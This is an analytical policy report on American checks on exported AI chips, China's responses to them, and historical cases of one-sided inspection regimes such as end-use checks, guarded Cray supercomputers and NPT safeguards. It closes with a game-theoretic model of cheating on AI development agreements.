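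Commentators still described security as a condition of buying the chips. Some observers told Asia Times that Beijing worried less about Nvidia locating its chips than about whether anyone could independently verify its promise that the chips had no kill switch. Jin Mei, a writer based in Guangdong, said that buyers must seek approval case by case and explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. She also wanted a clear check for back doors in place of Nvidia's assurances. Her account of the conditions is commentary, not a published rule.

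Nvidia was introducing its monitoring software at the same time. On 10 December 2025 it called the service optional and said that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. Less than a year later it made the tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, so a Chinese buyer who had suspected that an optional check would become a condition of supply was right. The software still does not shut chips down, and the requirement does not contradict what Nvidia said about its hardware.

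The H200 trade never stabilized. In March 2026 Nvidia said it was restarting production for China, according to headlines listed beside Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for Chinese buyers. When American officials considered capping H200 sales that month, another expert attributed the idea to anxiety over a lack of sales. Both comments suited Beijing's message, so they are weak evidence of what companies wanted.

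Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the licensed products, which included the H200, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Nvidia's data-centre sales to China are now close to zero, but this does not show that China refused American checks. Chinese officials had discouraged purchases, Washington had changed its terms more than once, and Trump was by then saying that he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips.

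Some Chinese buyers still want the chips enough to break American rules to get them. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is known for defence research, reportedly acquired several H200s despite the export controls. When reporters asked about the case in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of it. If the reports are correct, even an institution with good reason to fear a back door chose to acquire the chips.

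### Beijing's answers to the American measures of 2026

Chinese ministries have responded to most of this year's American chip measures in similar language. In April the commerce ministry said it would closely follow a group of House export-control bills and protect Chinese companies if the bills passed. Global Times' *China to closely follow progress of relevant legislation, carefully assess its impact* names only one of them, the MATCH Act, which concerns other countries' controls on chip hardware. In June, after the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes, the ministry asked Washington to "stop discriminatory measures against China", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

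China's closest thing to an official response to the Chip Security Act came in July 2026, when senators added the Act to the defence bill with two other China measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes a protest against all three together. The headline's complaint about supply chains applies equally to a ban on sales and a check on location. In its 2025 statement on the H20, the CAC was more specific and named tracking as the problem.

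China reacted most strongly to the November rule on remote access, which gave overseas data centres serving Chinese AI companies 90 days to obtain licences, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for the use of American law abroad. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked to resolve the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, blamed the rule on political pressure and rivalry between departments in Washington.

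Fleet Intelligence seems to have drawn no comparable official response. The foreign ministry took a question about Nvidia on 3 December, three days after the company announced the requirement, but it concerned Jensen Huang's testimony to Congress that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China. Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’* reports that the ministry said it did not know the details and had not changed its position. Beijing may have had little reason to comment on software that Nvidia imposed on cloud companies in third countries, and may have seen no benefit in defending the Chinese customers whom the software might expose.

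### Three explanations

Chinese officials may fear that the chips are unsafe, want to protect Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, or be using safety complaints to bargain. If they fear the chips, they should be strictest about government and military use and relax when somebody proves that a chip is clean. If they want to protect Chinese chip makers, proof should make little difference, and pressure on buyers should depend on whether Chinese chips can do the same job. If they are bargaining, their objections should grow or fade with the negotiations, even though the chip stays the same.

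Several ministries were involved, so the explanations can all be partly true. Schneider and Zhang suggest that the security services generally disliked foreign technology and wanted Nvidia to fight the tracking bills in Washington. Industrial officials could steer orders to Huawei, push Nvidia to lower its prices, or pretend to be reluctant so that Congress would worry less about the sales. Diplomats could present the return of the H20 as no favour, and so avoid owing Washington a concession on tariffs or rare earths.

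The table sets out how well each explanation accounts for the main events.

| What happened | Fear of the chips | Support for Chinese chips | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices were strictest on government and security work | Expected | Possible, but no reason for the distinction | No reason for the distinction |
| Yuyuan Tantian attacked the H20's speed and energy use | Not expected | Expected | Possible |
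| Commentators warmed to the H200 while asking for proof that it had no kill switch | Hard to explain | Expected, if Chinese chips were weak at training | Expected after an American concession |
| Ministries protested at losing access to chips abroad | Hard to explain | Possible while Chinese chips are scarce | Expected |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales to China fell to almost nothing | Possible | Possible | Possible |

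The warmer tone toward the H200 is the most informative of these responses. Between August and December 2025, nobody settled whether Nvidia's chips had back doors, and the H20 and H200 both had closed firmware. An official who mainly feared remote shutdown should have been at least as suspicious of the more powerful H200, because companies would rely on it more. Industrial policy explains the difference better. The H20 competed with Huawei's chips at running finished models, which is less demanding than training. The H200 could help with training, which DeepSeek had reportedly failed to do on Huawei's chips. However, the warmer comments came mostly from columnists, and the foreign ministry's one sentence made no commitment.

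Other evidence supports the industrial explanation. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, argued in *Back to the Future* that the Trump administration's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which the 2022 export controls had accelerated. CSET's *China Seeks A.I. Independence, Weakening Trump's Leverage* (2026) summarises a New York Times article from May that reported growing efforts by DeepSeek, Huawei and others to develop alternatives to American chips. But an official who feared American back doors would also want self-reliance, so Huawei's progress does not distinguish between the two motives.

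The timing of China's responses is limited evidence of its motives. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump. That suggests bargaining, but the threat also came a day after Washington announced the rule, so Washington had chosen the date. Any of the motives would explain the timing of the H20 summons, which came during trade talks, about two weeks after the sales ban was lifted and about one week after the White House plan.

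An independent inspection would better test why Beijing objects to the H200. If Nvidia let Chinese engineers examine the chip's firmware and confirm that the chip was running that same firmware, and Beijing still told companies to avoid it, fear of back doors could not be the main reason. If Beijing dropped its objection in return for lower tariffs, without any inspection, that would suggest the objection was a bargaining tactic. On present evidence, support for Chinese chips best explains how Beijing treats commercial buyers, and fear of American control probably explains its stricter line on government use.

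### Equal treatment and checks on American compute

Chinese officials appeal to equality between countries. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The foreign ministry argued along the same lines in November 2026 when it objected to "discriminatory lists" of Chinese institutions.

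Washington could end discrimination either by lifting a check from Malaysian and Chinese buyers or by extending it to data centres in Virginia and letting foreign governments see the results. China's commerce and foreign ministries have asked for restrictions to be lifted. In the statements described here, neither has asked for the same restrictions or inspections to apply to American companies.

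China's demand for security is also separate from any demand for reciprocity. When the CAC asked Nvidia for documents, and when Liu complained that outsiders could not check the H20's firmware, they wanted to know what was inside a chip that China was buying. Nvidia could answer both by opening the chip's design to inspection, without letting anyone into an American data centre.

Durdu opposed the Chip Security Act in her article but did not ask why it exempted American owners. She warned that governments might use the chips for surveillance, that attackers might exploit the tracking feature, and that American allies would lose trust too. She recommended that the United States choose transparent solutions that respected privacy, but did not propose that China should be able to check American chips.

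The officials' silence on reciprocal checks is weaker evidence than it may appear. They were responding to export controls, and a government that wants a restriction lifted has little reason to propose another for the other side. A Chinese negotiator discussing a limit on training might well insist on seeing American compute. Research comparing the two countries does not settle the matter either. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 44 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents and found substantial overlap on concerns such as algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems. But it deliberately excluded international declarations, where a government would be most likely to set out what it expected of others.

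China has accepted some mutual commitments on AI. Siddiqui and colleagues note that it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and agreed with the United States to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. Neither commitment included inspections. China did not sign the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, though the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the parallel pledges by companies.

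Scientists have gone further than governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement in Beijing that listed deceiving regulators among its red lines for AI. A later statement from Venice, in September 2024, called for research into how states could check safety claims, potentially including one another's. Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, signed it. This is the nearest Chinese endorsement of mutual verification, but the scientists signed as individuals and did not ask for access to American data centres.

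## When have states accepted checks that the other side did not face?

States have often accepted one-sided checks, usually to get something they could not easily buy elsewhere or build themselves. American officials have visited companies in China since 1998 to see what happened to sensitive American goods. In 1987 India agreed to buy an American supercomputer, which was then kept under American security in New Delhi until 1994. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civil nuclear material. It puts no such duty on the five nuclear powers it recognises.

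Two more treaties put the same duties on both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997.

| Case | What the inspected side gained | Who inspected | What the other side opened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use checks in China | Licensed American technology | American officials, with Beijing's consent | Nothing | Since 1998, with a gap of over two years before October 2022 |
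| Supercomputer in India | A machine that few countries outside the Western alliance could buy | American security staff | Nothing | Until 1994 |
| Safeguards under the NPT | Other members' promise not to build weapons, and civil nuclear trade | The IAEA | Some civil plants, by choice | Since 1970 |
| INF missile plants | The same access to a plant on the other side | Each side's own officials | A matching plant | 1988 to 2001 |
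| Chemical Weapons Convention | The same checks on every other member | An international body | The same as everyone else | Since 1997 |

### American visits to Chinese companies

End-use checks in China began after President Clinton's June 1998 summit in Beijing. By October 2000 the Commerce Department had completed 100, according to *Commerce Department Completes 100th End Use Check in China* (2000).

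China tried to keep tight control of checks on American high-performance computers, according to the Select Committee's *Concerns Over High Performance*, from a House investigation under Representative Christopher Cox. It treated American requests for checks as non-binding and reserved the right to refuse them. If it agreed, one of its own ministries would do the checking, and American embassy staff could attend only by invitation. It would allow no check once a computer had been in the country for six months. The committee found these terms "wholly inadequate". Checks on other goods may have been less restricted, since Commerce described its hundred checks as visits by its own representatives.

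The visits were often shallow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 7,680 licences that Commerce approved between fiscal 2000 and 2002 for 14 "countries of concern", including 2,644 for China. Commerce followed up 428 of them after shipment, or about 6 per cent. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reports that Commerce's agents rated 62 of those checks favourable without seeing the goods, and made 104 at the importer's office instead of where the goods were in use. Nine of the 25 companies that GAO contacted in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia said that American officials had neither asked about the licence conditions nor tried to verify them.

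Access also varied by country. Russia and Hong Kong did not require advance notice of a visit. India kept American officials out of some facilities until May 2003, when it let them into every facility they asked to see. China limited the number of checks each year.

In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said had resolved a long-standing issue. The text is classified, but GAO reported that it allowed more checks. That October, Kenneth Juster, the under secretary who ran BIS, said his teams were making visits on the agreed schedule, had met no resistance and had found no diversions, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004).

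Juster also said that Washington could be more flexible with export licences only if a country gave it access. India had recently made a similar bargain. It agreed to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In return, the United States allowed cooperation on commercial space programmes and exports to power plants at Indian nuclear facilities already under safeguards.

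Washington tried to extend the idea in June 2007 with the Validated End-User programme, which let selected Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licences in exchange for keeping records and accepting on-site reviews by American officials. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) reports that in October 2007 China's commerce ministry forbade Chinese organisations to host foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission. The ministry also asked the US Commerce Department to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms for the reviews. Commerce requested one review under the 2004 understanding, but the two sides then agreed to postpone it. GAO recommended suspending the programme, but Commerce maintained that the 2004 understanding was enough.

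The Chinese companies had agreed to the reviews, but their government had not. Nvidia's tracking of overseas cloud providers also requires the customer's consent, so the customer's government could object in the same way.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports testimony by Kevin Kurland, a senior Commerce enforcement official, that before October 2022 China had allowed no end-use checks in over two years. Commerce already kept an Unverified List of companies whose good faith it could not confirm and a much harsher Entity List, which cuts companies off from many American goods. That October, it adopted a policy under which it could move a company from the first list to the second if the company did not allow a check within 60 days. A rule in the Federal Register (2022) put 31 Chinese entities on the Unverified List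 and removed nine that had passed. It also made sustained non-cooperation by the host government a possible reason for putting a company on the Entity List. Kurland said that Commerce completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year.

Kurland was defending his own department's policy, but other figures support him. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) shows that post-shipment checks selected for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022. The figures include Hong Kong, which may explain the 84 checks shown for fiscal 2021, when, according to Kurland, mainland China allowed none. The threat probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway.

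These checks cover very little of the trade. Commerce selected 642 over the five years to 2024, when American companies sent about 9.3 million shipments to China and Hong Kong, or one check for roughly every 14,600 shipments. Most of those shipments probably needed no licence, so the share of sensitive shipments checked must be higher. Commerce also wasted some of the access it had. The inspector general found that 23 of the 642 checks never took place and that officials left another 76 open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year. As a result, 13 Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results stayed off the department's watch list. BIS managers learned of this only from the audit.

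Beijing still has a say over each visit. In 2024 a House committee complained that checks in China needed Chinese approval and had to take place within 180 days of shipment, while American officers elsewhere often had up to five years, according to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024). The Cox committee had described almost the same limit, six months, 25 years earlier. US staffing is another limit. At a House hearing in 2026, a congresswoman said BIS had only 11 officers making these checks abroad, Lokmat Times reported. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of China blocking requests for long periods.

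Beijing bargained over who came, when and how often. None of these accounts mentions a Chinese request to inspect anything in the United States.

### Supercomputers under American guard

The United States put much tighter conditions on a few supercomputers. India wanted one from Cray Research, an American company, for its weather service. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the machine could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones took more than 150. American officials worried that it could also be used to design nuclear weapons and break secret codes. India had already exploded a nuclear device, and Pakistan was reportedly close to doing so.

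India first asked for Cray's dual-processor XMP-24, but Washington refused to sell it. In 1987 Washington offered the single-processor XMP-14 instead, in a deal worth about $20 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. Cray had sold that model only to America's Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company, and India was the first Third World country cleared to buy it. Natwar Singh, a minister at the external affairs ministry, defended the smaller machine in the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament. He said that it met India's needs and used the same processors as the larger one, and that the two governments would consult regularly so that later sales kept pace with India's growing capability.

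In *Fray over Cray*, Martin and Raghuram write that the sale of a Cray computer to India came with strict conditions, and that the machine stayed under direct American security at the national forecasting centre in the capital until 1994. Although the Indian government was paying for the computer, an Indian newspaper complained that engineers working on a combat aircraft could not use it for urgent calculations.

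Hong Kong's weather observatory accepted similar terms to get a Cray supercomputer. The machine sat behind a glazed wall, monitored by cameras around the clock, and only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. These rules were meant to keep China from diverting it to other work. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster there, told Tech Monitor that they barred him from using it.

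China also wanted a Cray supercomputer. The Los Angeles Times' *China Computer Sale Causes Split* (1992) reported that in December 1992 the Bush administration was divided over selling one to China's State Meteorological Administration, with the State and Commerce departments in favour and the Pentagon opposed. China already had its own supercomputer, the Galaxy-II. According to an assessment held by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, the Galaxy-II was adequate for forecasting, but Chinese meteorologists would almost certainly prefer a Cray because it was faster, more reliable and easier to use. A Cray would also have let Chinese scientists share software with foreign colleagues, since most weather centres elsewhere ran Crays. Chinese companies have had similar reasons to prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Judging by the terms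 the Cox committee described, though, China's preference for the American machine did not make it as accommodating as India.

The conditions on supercomputers did not last. Later in the 1990s, Cray was offering India much more advanced machines in competition with Indian-made ones, and Washington had relaxed its restrictions. *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons technology, reports that a change in American policy ended security plans for machines below 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. Israel's new Cray, at 2,625 million, was well under that limit. Experts from five American agencies had voted against the sale in October 1995 because the machine was going to a secret site, but officials later approved it.

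### The American offer to open its own reactors

India never joined the NPT, on the ground that the treaty discriminated between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. It did accept American security around a Cray, but those conditions covered one machine and ended within a few years. Under the NPT, India would have had to give up nuclear weapons indefinitely and open all its nuclear material to inspection, while China, its neighbour and rival, kept its weapons and did not have to accept the same inspections.

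The negotiators were open about this inequality. A September 1967 draft in a State Department history of the talks put safeguards only on "each non-nuclear-weapon State Party". A week earlier, Johnson (1967) had argued in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* that the issue was no longer whether some nations had nuclear weapons and others did not. He wanted nations to keep a bad situation from getting worse.

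Several industrialised countries without nuclear weapons objected on more commercial grounds, fearing that safeguards would impose costs on their nuclear industries that American and British competitors did not bear, and that inspectors might steal industrial secrets or expose confidential contracts. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards, except those directly related to national security. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. Britain made a similar offer two days later. According to a press report from the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the American offer covered more than 80 reactors, and Washington officials stressed that it was voluntary.

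The American safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in December 1980, 13 years after the United States offered to accept safeguards. The NPT had entered into force in 1970, and negotiators had settled the agreement's terms in 1977. Britain's agreement took effect in 1978, France's in 1981 and the Soviet Union's in 1985. *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (Von Baeckmann, 1988) compares these agreements with the safeguards that other countries had to accept. The nuclear powers could withdraw material from safeguards at any time by giving notice. The American and British agreements covered all civil facilities, while the Soviet Union listed certain power stations and research reactors.

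In practice, the IAEA inspected very little in the nuclear powers. Early planners had suggested that it spend between a fifth and a third of the effort needed to inspect their civil plants fully, but it never reached that level. In 1986 its inspectors spent about 900 days in the four countries combined, against about 7,400 in states without nuclear weapons. In the United States they visited one fuel factory and two power reactors.

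The IAEA mostly stayed away because of the cost and the small benefit, according to *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), an article on the blog Arms Control Wonk. Everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, so checking one more civil reactor would prove little. Soon after 1993 the IAEA estimated that safeguards on all civil nuclear activities in the nuclear powers would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States calculated that covering all nuclear material at about 875 sites in those countries and in India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 inspector-days a year, compared with the 8,200 the agency was then using.

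Von Baeckmann had no doubt that the nuclear powers' offers to accept safeguards had helped persuade other states to accept them too. He cited a declaration that West Germany made when it signed the NPT, and the nuclear powers had given this as their reason for the agreements. As an adviser to the IAEA's head of safeguards, he had some stake in the answer. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes West Germany as still undecided in the months after negotiations ended, despite special American assurances. Brazil would not sign, so Argentina and Chile would not either. Australia's prime minister did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons for 25 years without knowing how his region would change. Opening American reactors to inspection addressed West Germany's worry about industrial competition but not Australia's worry about security.

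Nuclear powers have also accepted inspections through commercial deals. Russia's contract to supply enrichment plants to China called for safeguards on one of them, so the IAEA inspects it. Some commercial contracts for reprocessing, the chemical treatment of spent nuclear fuel, call for safeguards on plutonium in France and Britain. In the reprocessing contracts, the seller accepted inspection. A buyer of AI chips with enough bargaining power could ask for a similar clause.

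The nuclear powers opened too little to inspection to end the complaints. In 2010 the members of the NPT called for wider safeguards in those states, though only under the voluntary agreements and as money allowed. In 2013 a member of the IAEA's board was still urging the nuclear powers to open more of their enrichment and reprocessing plants. Arms Control Wonk concludes that most states without nuclear weapons care much more about the nuclear powers' failure to disarm than about unequal inspections.

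### Treaties with the same checks on both sides

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make the treaty possible.

Article XI of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let each side station inspectors at the gates of one missile plant on the other's territory for 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk in Russia, where workers were still assembling a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The United States had no comparable plant, so Soviet inspectors went to a former missile factory at Magna, Utah, where they could expect to learn much less than the Americans did at Votkinsk. The United States accepted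 a permanent Soviet presence partly to match the access it wanted for itself. The arrangement lasted the full 13 years, continuing after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member. Members declare their relevant sites, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. Any member can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, although none did in the convention's first 25 years. However, the American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

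American and Chinese weapons laboratories also worked together on verification in the 1990s. Their scientists exchanged visits and developed ways to account for nuclear material, which any inspection system needs. The exchanges collapsed at the end of the decade after the Cox committee and other Americans accused China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets. The two sides had taken part as equals, so unfair terms did not cause the collapse. Verification experts from weapons laboratories need to meet each other, but security services suspect them of spying more than anyone else.

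### What persuaded the inspected side

In the sales, the buyer wanted the goods badly enough that the seller did not have to accept checks in return. The consequences of refusing also mattered. China let American officials back in after Commerce threatened to cut off its companies, and India accepted guards because it could not get a Cray supercomputer any other way. Neither government seems to have liked the terms, and China narrowed them whenever it could.

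Opening the stronger side's own facilities mattered more in the treaties than in computer sales. A country that joined the NPT gave up a military option in return for other countries' promises, which were harder to value than a computer. The United States gave up little by offering to open reactors to inspection, and the offer probably won some support among industrial states that wanted a sign of fairness. It made less difference to countries whose doubts were about security. At Magna, the United States opened a plant of limited interest in return for access to a more important Soviet one. A largely symbolic opening can therefore help if the inspected side objects mainly to its status or commercial position.

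These cases may make one-sided checks look easier to obtain than they are, because in most of them the states agreed. Buyers who rejected a sale because of its conditions leave fewer records.

### Where chips differ

Chip sales to the Gulf have begun to follow the supercomputer pattern. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, one in Saudi Arabia, provided that both met security and reporting requirements. Both companies wanted the chips enough to accept the requirements, though a year is too short to tell whether such terms will last.

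Guards could watch one Cray supercomputer but not every shipment of AI chips. Checking chips by software or timed signals costs much less per chip than a visit and does not need the host government's approval each time. The buyer's government would therefore lose most of the control that China has used since 1998 to limit American visits. To regain it, Beijing would have to forbid companies to run the software or block its traffic. This makes remote checks more useful to Washington, but may make them harder for Beijing to accept than occasional visits.

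The lower cost also weakens the IAEA's main reason for leaving American plants uninspected. If American chips already carry the same feature, Washington could open some of them to location checks without paying for tens of thousands of inspector-days. But Johnson's exception for national security would be hard to copy. Inspectors can usually tell a civil power station from a weapons plant, but the same data centre can train a commercial model and run military work on the same day. If the owner could withdraw chips from the checks by giving notice, as the nuclear powers can withdraw material, the checks would show very little about how the United States was using its compute.

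Limited checks on American sites might be enough for export enforcement, because they could answer a Malaysian company's complaint about unequal treatment, as Johnson's offer was meant to answer West Germany's. But they would not be enough for an agreement limiting AI training. The IAEA gained little from checking American reactors because nobody doubted that the United States had the bomb. Under a training limit, China would mainly want to check the work inside American data centres.

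Computation is also harder to observe than missiles or reactors. Harack and colleagues argue that one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computing without its cooperation, so satellites and spies are less useful than they were for policing arms agreements. They think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but might be able to after about five years of serious effort. In their view, states can already verify the transfer of chips to another country, provided the seller can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse.

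Bargains like those over supercomputers may be possible for AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States could confirm how buyers used exported chips, it might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. China would then accept checks in return for chips it cannot now legally buy, on terms close to those India accepted for its Cray supercomputer. The conditions on the Cray lapsed as the technology spread, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably expect the same to happen with chips.

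## Why would a buyer refuse, or accept, checks the seller escapes?

A buyer that rejects the seller's checks has to do without the seller's chips, so its decision depends on how badly it needs the chips and how much harm the checks could do. A cloud company in Malaysia may lose little by showing where its chips are. China could lose more because it is competing with the United States to build the most capable AI, and a one-sided agreement could hold it to a limit that the United States secretly ignored.

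### The case for the seller's terms

A seller may set conditions on its goods, and a buyer who dislikes them can decline. Similarly, a landlord can inspect a tenant's flat without letting the tenant inspect his own house. Checking only the buyer also fits the problem of smuggling, since a chip that stays in Virginia has not reached a forbidden buyer.

Checks may also make some sales possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls alone do not let officials confirm who uses a chip after its sale. An official who cannot check must either trust the buyer or refuse the sale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that, for governments that already control exports, verification is a more refined tool than an embargo. A Malaysian company that wants chips would probably also prefer verification to an embargo.

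But the landlord still owns the flat, whereas the seller no longer owns the chip. This does not make the checks illegitimate, since export law often attaches conditions to goods after a sale, but the seller needs a better reason the longer a condition lasts and the more of the buyer's work it covers. For example, a requirement to keep the chips out of China is easier to defend than a ban on training large models.

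Buyers also have limited freedom to decline. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Biden administration's policy assumed that foreign governments would accept procedural hurdles to get better American technology. China has a further complaint, since American controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips. A seller that obstructs a buyer's attempts to make its own chips has a weaker argument that the buyer is free to walk away. Washington would answer that it doesn't owe a rival the chips or the machines.

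Smugglers can buy chips in the United States and export them illegally, so location checks on American-owned chips would also help enforcement. This is a good argument for covering American chips, but not for showing the results to Beijing, because Washington could run the checks alone.

### What the buyer could lose

A buyer may fear that a foreign government will switch off chips that its hospitals, banks or ministries rely on. Location checks do not give the seller this power, but requiring chips to have an operating licence would. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that chips could accept a licence signed by any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. Their proposed device might also always allow small computations. Another option would replace the seller's control with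 mutual vulnerability by letting each bloc disable much of the other's AI compute. None of these proposals protects a buyer today, although the seller can fairly say that its current checks cannot switch chips off.

Checks can also leak information. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, objected to the original Chip Security Act partly because tracking could reveal sensitive sites and give attackers a new target. Hoefer also thought honest firms would bear the cost while smugglers evaded the system. The war with Iran has made the worry about sensitive sites more concrete. In March 2026 attacks hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), EnterpriseAM reports, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because of the centre's role in American military intelligence.

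The seller can reply that timed signals only place a chip within hundreds of kilometres, and that satellites can already find the largest data centres. That is a good answer on location, but a record of how many chips a site holds and how much power they draw would be more useful to a spy, since a sudden rise across thousands of chips might mean that a large training run had begun. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, expect that some owners would reject chips that "call home" with details of their activity, and prefer devices that check compliance on the spot. Ammann helped write the FlexHEG proposal, so she has an interest in that solution.

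A buyer that accepts today's rules can face different ones after it has built its data centres. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let Abu Dhabi's G42 and its cloud division Core42 import advanced chips without individual licences. This permission ends on 6 April 2027 unless the two become American companies or obtain renewed approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that the condition took up 17 of the rule's roughly 5,000 words, and that American export-control experts had never seen anything like it. They did not know whether G42 could comply by registering in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake.

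Washington could say that G42 is still better off than it was before July, and that every government changes its export rules as threats change. A buyer could ask for a fixed term, notice of changes, and a share in making the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips whose rules might be controlled by anyone from the owner to a quorum of states. But under a quorum, the United States would need other governments' consent to respond to a new smuggling route, and few sellers would concede that to make a sale.

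Finally, one-sided checks give the buyer no evidence about the seller's own conduct. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call this the assurance dilemma. They cite an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. A Chinese official could give the same answer about the United States. Once both governments have promised to limit what they build, the seller can no longer reply that it promised nothing about its own compute.

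### When does cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask whether two powers would keep such a promise. Each power either respects an agreement on AI development or secretly breaks it. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, it leaves the agreement too, and both race. The model uses these quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of an agreement that both sides keep. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1 and measure everything else against it.
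- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an open race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war between great powers or humans losing control of AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it was the first to break the agreement.

Both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. A cheat therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins, so the expected value of cheating is

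U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D).

The agreement holds if cheating is worth less than 1 to both sides. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the chance of winning, which is less than 1 if that chance is below 0.74. Checks are meant to catch a cheat before its lead pushes its chance of winning above that level. Between equal powers, very fast detection would keep the chance close to 0.5.

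The value of 1.5 for winning is a judgement. Aarne and Petrie think that a state which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. They base the chance of catastrophe on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They raise this to 10 per cent because the survey did not assume an uncoordinated race and probably left out lesser disasters.

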